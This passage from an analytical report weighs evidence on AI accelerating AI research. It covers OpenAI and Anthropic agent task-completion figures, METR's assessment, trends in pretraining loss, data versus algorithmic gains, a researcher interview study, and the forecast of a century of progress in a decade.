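TASTE measures agreement with experts, who may be wrong about which proposals are better. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems are sometimes better than human experts at predicting which research ideas will work. A model could be good at forecasting experimental results but poor at recognising which ones would matter.

### OpenAI's record of research tasks

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The number of experiments per researcher was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025. Agents had become so good at fixing infrastructure problems that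 one team stopped holding office hours for colleagues who needed help. High-level planning was still a very small part of what the agents wrote.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated how often agents finish research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the figures.

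| Time a person would need | Completed unaided in March | Completed unaided in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied greatly by type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks writing the code that serves models to users.

Agents almost certainly improved between March and October, but the table may not show by how much. OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. If agents consistently succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, an increase in monitoring from a fifth of requests to three-fifths would raise overall success from 36% to 57% with no improvement in the agents. The table could also understate the improvement, since the September record describes researchers handing over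 longer and harder work as the agents improved. An AI classifier judged success in that earlier record, and task lengths are estimates, so errors in either could shift the percentages.

Anthropic's figures rose even faster. Chan and colleagues report that AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March and 26% in August. The two companies count different things, so we can't tell from these figures which is further ahead.

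### From completed tasks to faster progress

OpenAI writes that progress will probably not keep pace with these measures. Amdahl's law helps explain why. If agents complete 46% of a project's three-hour tasks without using any human time, the human part of the work becomes 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. In March, when the share was 23%, the factor was 1.3. This doubling of the share therefore speeds up the human part by a factor of about 1.4.

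Checking the agent's work reduces the speedup. If a researcher spends half an hour per task checking whether the agent succeeded, the speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.4 in October, and from 1.3 to about 1.07 in March. Checking matters more when tasks depend on one another. An agent that succeeds 46% of the time will complete five such tasks in a row only about 2% of the time if its failures are independent, so a person has to step in during nearly every long project. In OpenAI's September record, over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

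The extra work may also be less valuable than the old. A researcher who can start an experiment by typing a sentence will run some that were not previously worth the trouble, and researchers will on average learn less from these additional experiments. The same applies to additional code. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as before AI, and Thomas Kwa argues in METR's notes that this implies they were plausibly more than twice as productive. For example, if coding contributes a third of a researcher's output and each doubling of code raises output by the same percentage, eight times as much code gives 8^(1/3) = 2 times as much research.

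Computing power also limits progress. In August 2026, new security rules cut the computing power allocated to OpenAI's Astra models by 59% in a week, and other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. This suggests that OpenAI's researchers wanted to run more experiments than their chips allowed.

### An outside assessment of Anthropic

METR tried to measure the speedup of research as a whole in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which its staff had unusually deep access to the company. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's research had sped up over the previous year and attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

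Outsiders can't check this estimate properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations. It was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that the redactions affected important evidence.

Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half once one counts the growth in computing power for research. He uses a formula from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45. If a company doubles both, progress doubles. If it doubles only labour, progress rises by 46%, so a forecaster who credited the whole doubling to labour would overstate labour's effect by a factor of more than two. However, some of the growth in computing power may be an indirect effect of AI, because a company with more productive researchers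 has good reason to buy them more chips, though it still has to pay for the chips and find a supplier.

By the same formula, if AI really made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, progress with the same chips would be about 4^0.55 = 2.1 times as fast. OpenAI's researchers gave answers that imply a smaller speedup. In a hypothetical survey that EconoTimes describes, the median researcher would have given up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep coding agents. A team with 60% of its staff would make 0.6^0.55, or 76%, of its former progress, so agents that make up for the loss speed up progress about 1.3-fold. The answer about computing power implies a speedup of about 1.2-fold.

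These answers are guesses about a hypothetical trade, and the exponents are uncertain. METR's first trial found that programmers overestimated how much AI helped them, but researchers who have reorganised their work around agents could also underestimate it. The range from 1.2 to more than 2 suggests that people outside the companies know very little.

### The fall in pretraining loss

Other records measure the models themselves. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token. Its loss is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 4 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures.

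*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code, which OpenAI had kept out of their training. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses because he wants AI companies to use the measure for shared safety limits. He thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027.

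Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. At those rates, it fell by about 0.12 in the nine months after February 2026, compared with 0.07 in the three years before.

Steady growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. Under the usual scaling laws, each fivefold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, so with steady growth the loss should fall by less each year. Either something else must have improved, or OpenAI must have started using much more computing power for pretraining than before.

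In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) offers an explanation that doesn't depend on AI having helped. In this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. It applied two years of accumulated human research in one model in about March 2026, and trained several larger models on chips it already had. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but treats it as the default explanation until there is a better one.

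The earlier losses fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-4 differed little from GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Much of the sevenfold ratio therefore comes from comparing a recovery with a period of little progress. The recent pace is roughly three times the average since about the start of 2023. This is still a large acceleration, but a few months of data are too few to tell whether OpenAI was catching up or had begun to improve faster for good.

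Mowshowitz also mentions possible faults in the measurement. OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the published figures may not correct for this. The company admits that its test sample is small, and Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact, which Mowshowitz doubts but considers possible. Because the sample is entirely code, the fall could also partly reflect training on more code rather than better prediction in general.

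Loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models that had roughly the same loss. GPT-4o scored 127 on a capability index and o3 scored 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Capabilities can therefore improve rapidly while pretraining stalls, as happened between 2023 and late 2025.

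The reverse may have happened in 2026, when the prediction loss of OpenAI's models broke its trend but two broad indices of capability did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). On 5 December, METR's researchers hypothesized that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning. The indices might also be missing some of the improvement, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

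Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability around the release of the first reasoning models in 2024, though it warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. AI systems did little AI research in 2024, so people must have caused most of that acceleration. Faster improvement on capability measures therefore does not by itself show that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

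### Algorithms, data and computing power

Feedback through software also requires that better methods, and not just larger training runs, drive AI progress. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

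Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, which would be a 125-fold increase in three years. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a model trained with 10²⁶ operations used only about five times as much. This was less than outsiders had assumed. Kaplan says that public estimates of the computing behind Claude have typically been too high.

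Anthropic might still have needed as many chips to make the same progress, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Counts of the operations used to train a finished model usually exclude these earlier experiments. Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. It is also unclear from his statement how much of the algorithmic progress came from AI systems rather than from people.

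In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) estimated the pace of such progress from outside the companies. They combined many tests into one scale of capability so that they could compare models that had no tests in common. They estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability fell about sixfold each year, which is equivalent to halving every 4.6 months.

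The estimate mostly covers years in which people did nearly all the research, so it is a baseline for judging later claims of acceleration. Progress in 2026 would have to exceed sixfold a year on the same measure to count as faster. Earlier work found a gain of about threefold a year, but it looked only at pretraining. The newer estimate also includes later stages of training, and developers may have aimed their training at the kinds of questions in the tests, so the difference between the two estimates is not evidence of acceleration.

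"Algorithmic" is also a loose term for everything other than computing power. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated two of its components, data and model design. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building models and a public collection of training text, then trained small models with different combinations of the two. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better model design only 3.7 times. Multiplying the two gives a gain of about 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year.

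Their experiment used only public methods and very small models, and some improvements bring much larger gains at greater scale, so the result doesn't contradict the sixfold estimate. It does raise the question of what automated researchers would have to do to sustain progress. Agents can rewrite training code by themselves, but some of the best data has come from the internet and from human experts. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current pace. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own practice material and check it automatically. It is much less clear how they could do this in fields where checking an answer requires a slow experiment or an expert.

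### How researchers read the evidence

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when overall progress in AI capabilities is twice as fast as the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. The company had said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Based on METR's assessment of Anthropic, Ajeya Cotra thinks the company had already met it, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. Whether the acceleration will compound is the main point in dispute, because a single doubling of speed would be expected from a very good research tool as well as from the start of an explosion.

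Tom Davidson is more cautious about the same assessment. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), he substantially revises his expectation of when AI will fully automate AI research, but only moderately revises the chance that progress will then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: more capable AI provides more research labour, the labour adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. He thinks recent evidence greatly strengthens the first step, but leaves open whether a shortage of computing power will weaken the second.

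Davidson argues that anyone who accepts that progress has sped up must think some part of this loop is stronger than expected. Even someone who denies that AI supplied much labour would have to conclude that research effort yields more than people thought. But if companies greatly increased their computing power for research, as Tadepalli argues, progress could speed up without any part of the loop being stronger than expected. In a revised version of the post, Davidson accepts that the cause of the speedup is uncertain.

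*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with a wider range of researchers, held in August and September 2025, before most of this evidence existed. The interviewers invited 182 researchers and spoke to 25, of whom 11 worked or had worked at leading AI companies and nine were academics. The interviews covered whether AI would automate AI research, how this would unfold, whether companies would release the resulting systems, and what governments should do.

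Seventeen of the 25 participants described roughly the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming and then takes over more and more of AI research. One professor predicted that people would then become the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them. Twenty participants named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Participants disagreed about what would come after full automation. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, and participants gave very different dates. Of the 20 who clearly addressed the release of such systems, half expected companies to keep them for internal use, and a fifth expected a public release. Participants were also split on whether governments should set "red lines" that AI developers must not cross, although almost all favoured more transparency.

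The sample can't show what share of the profession holds any of these views. Only one in seven of those invited took part. Field and colleagues found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI, and others through personal connections, so people who consider the subject a waste of time are probably underrepresented. The difference between company researchers and academics is hard to interpret because company researchers see unreleased systems but also chose employers whose plans depend on those systems succeeding. The shared forecast about programming has held up well, but it was the easier part, and the disagreement about what follows is still unresolved.

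### The forecast of a century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers at Forethought, consider it likely that advanced AI will produce a hundred years' worth of technological progress in less than ten. This forecast goes beyond what any of these records can show. Amodei had made a similar forecast for biology, but theirs covers science and technology as a whole.

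Whether historical rates of technological progress predict the effects of AI systems that conduct research depends on how fast research inputs grow. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. Developers increase the computing used in leading training runs about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms make that computing about three times as effective each year. Together, these raise "effective" training computing more than tenfold a year. Improvements after pretraining add roughly another factor of three, for a total of more than 30-fold a year. Developers can also run more copies of each model as the number of chips grows and software becomes more efficient. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the total cognitive labour of AI is growing more than 500 times as fast as that of humans.

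Such growth can go unnoticed for a long time and then become overwhelming. If human effort grows 4% a year and AI labour grows 500 times as fast, AI labour grows 2,000% a year, becoming 21 times as large each year. The table starts when AI does 1% as much research as people do.

| Year | Human research | AI research | Growth of the total over the previous year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.01 | |
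| 1 | 1.04 | 0.21 | 24% |
| 2 | 1.08 | 4.4 | 339% |
| 3 | 1.12 | 93 | 1,600% |

Jones's equation for the growth of ideas gives a rough estimate of the research the forecast requires. If human research effort grows 4% a year, the next century will contain as much research as about 1,260 years at today's level. Completing that work in a decade would take an average of 126 times today's effort, assuming AI labour is a perfect substitute for human labour and doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research. In the table, AI passes that level early in the fourth year. It could stop growing at 200 times today's human effort and still complete the century's research within the decade. If doubling the number of researchers makes research only 1.4 times as fast, the requirement rises to about 970 times today's effort.

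The calculation therefore leaves room for AI growth to slow considerably. Its weak point is how it converts computing into research. A 21-fold increase in AI labour might consist mostly of more copies of systems that can't do the necessary work, and even capable systems would have to wait for experiments. The table also assumes that AI labour keeps growing after it equals human labour, which would require chips, electricity and money to keep up.

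MacAskill and Moorhouse expect larger gains in mathematics and computer science than in particle physics or drug development, and they expect political institutions to lag behind. At ten times the historical pace, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum.
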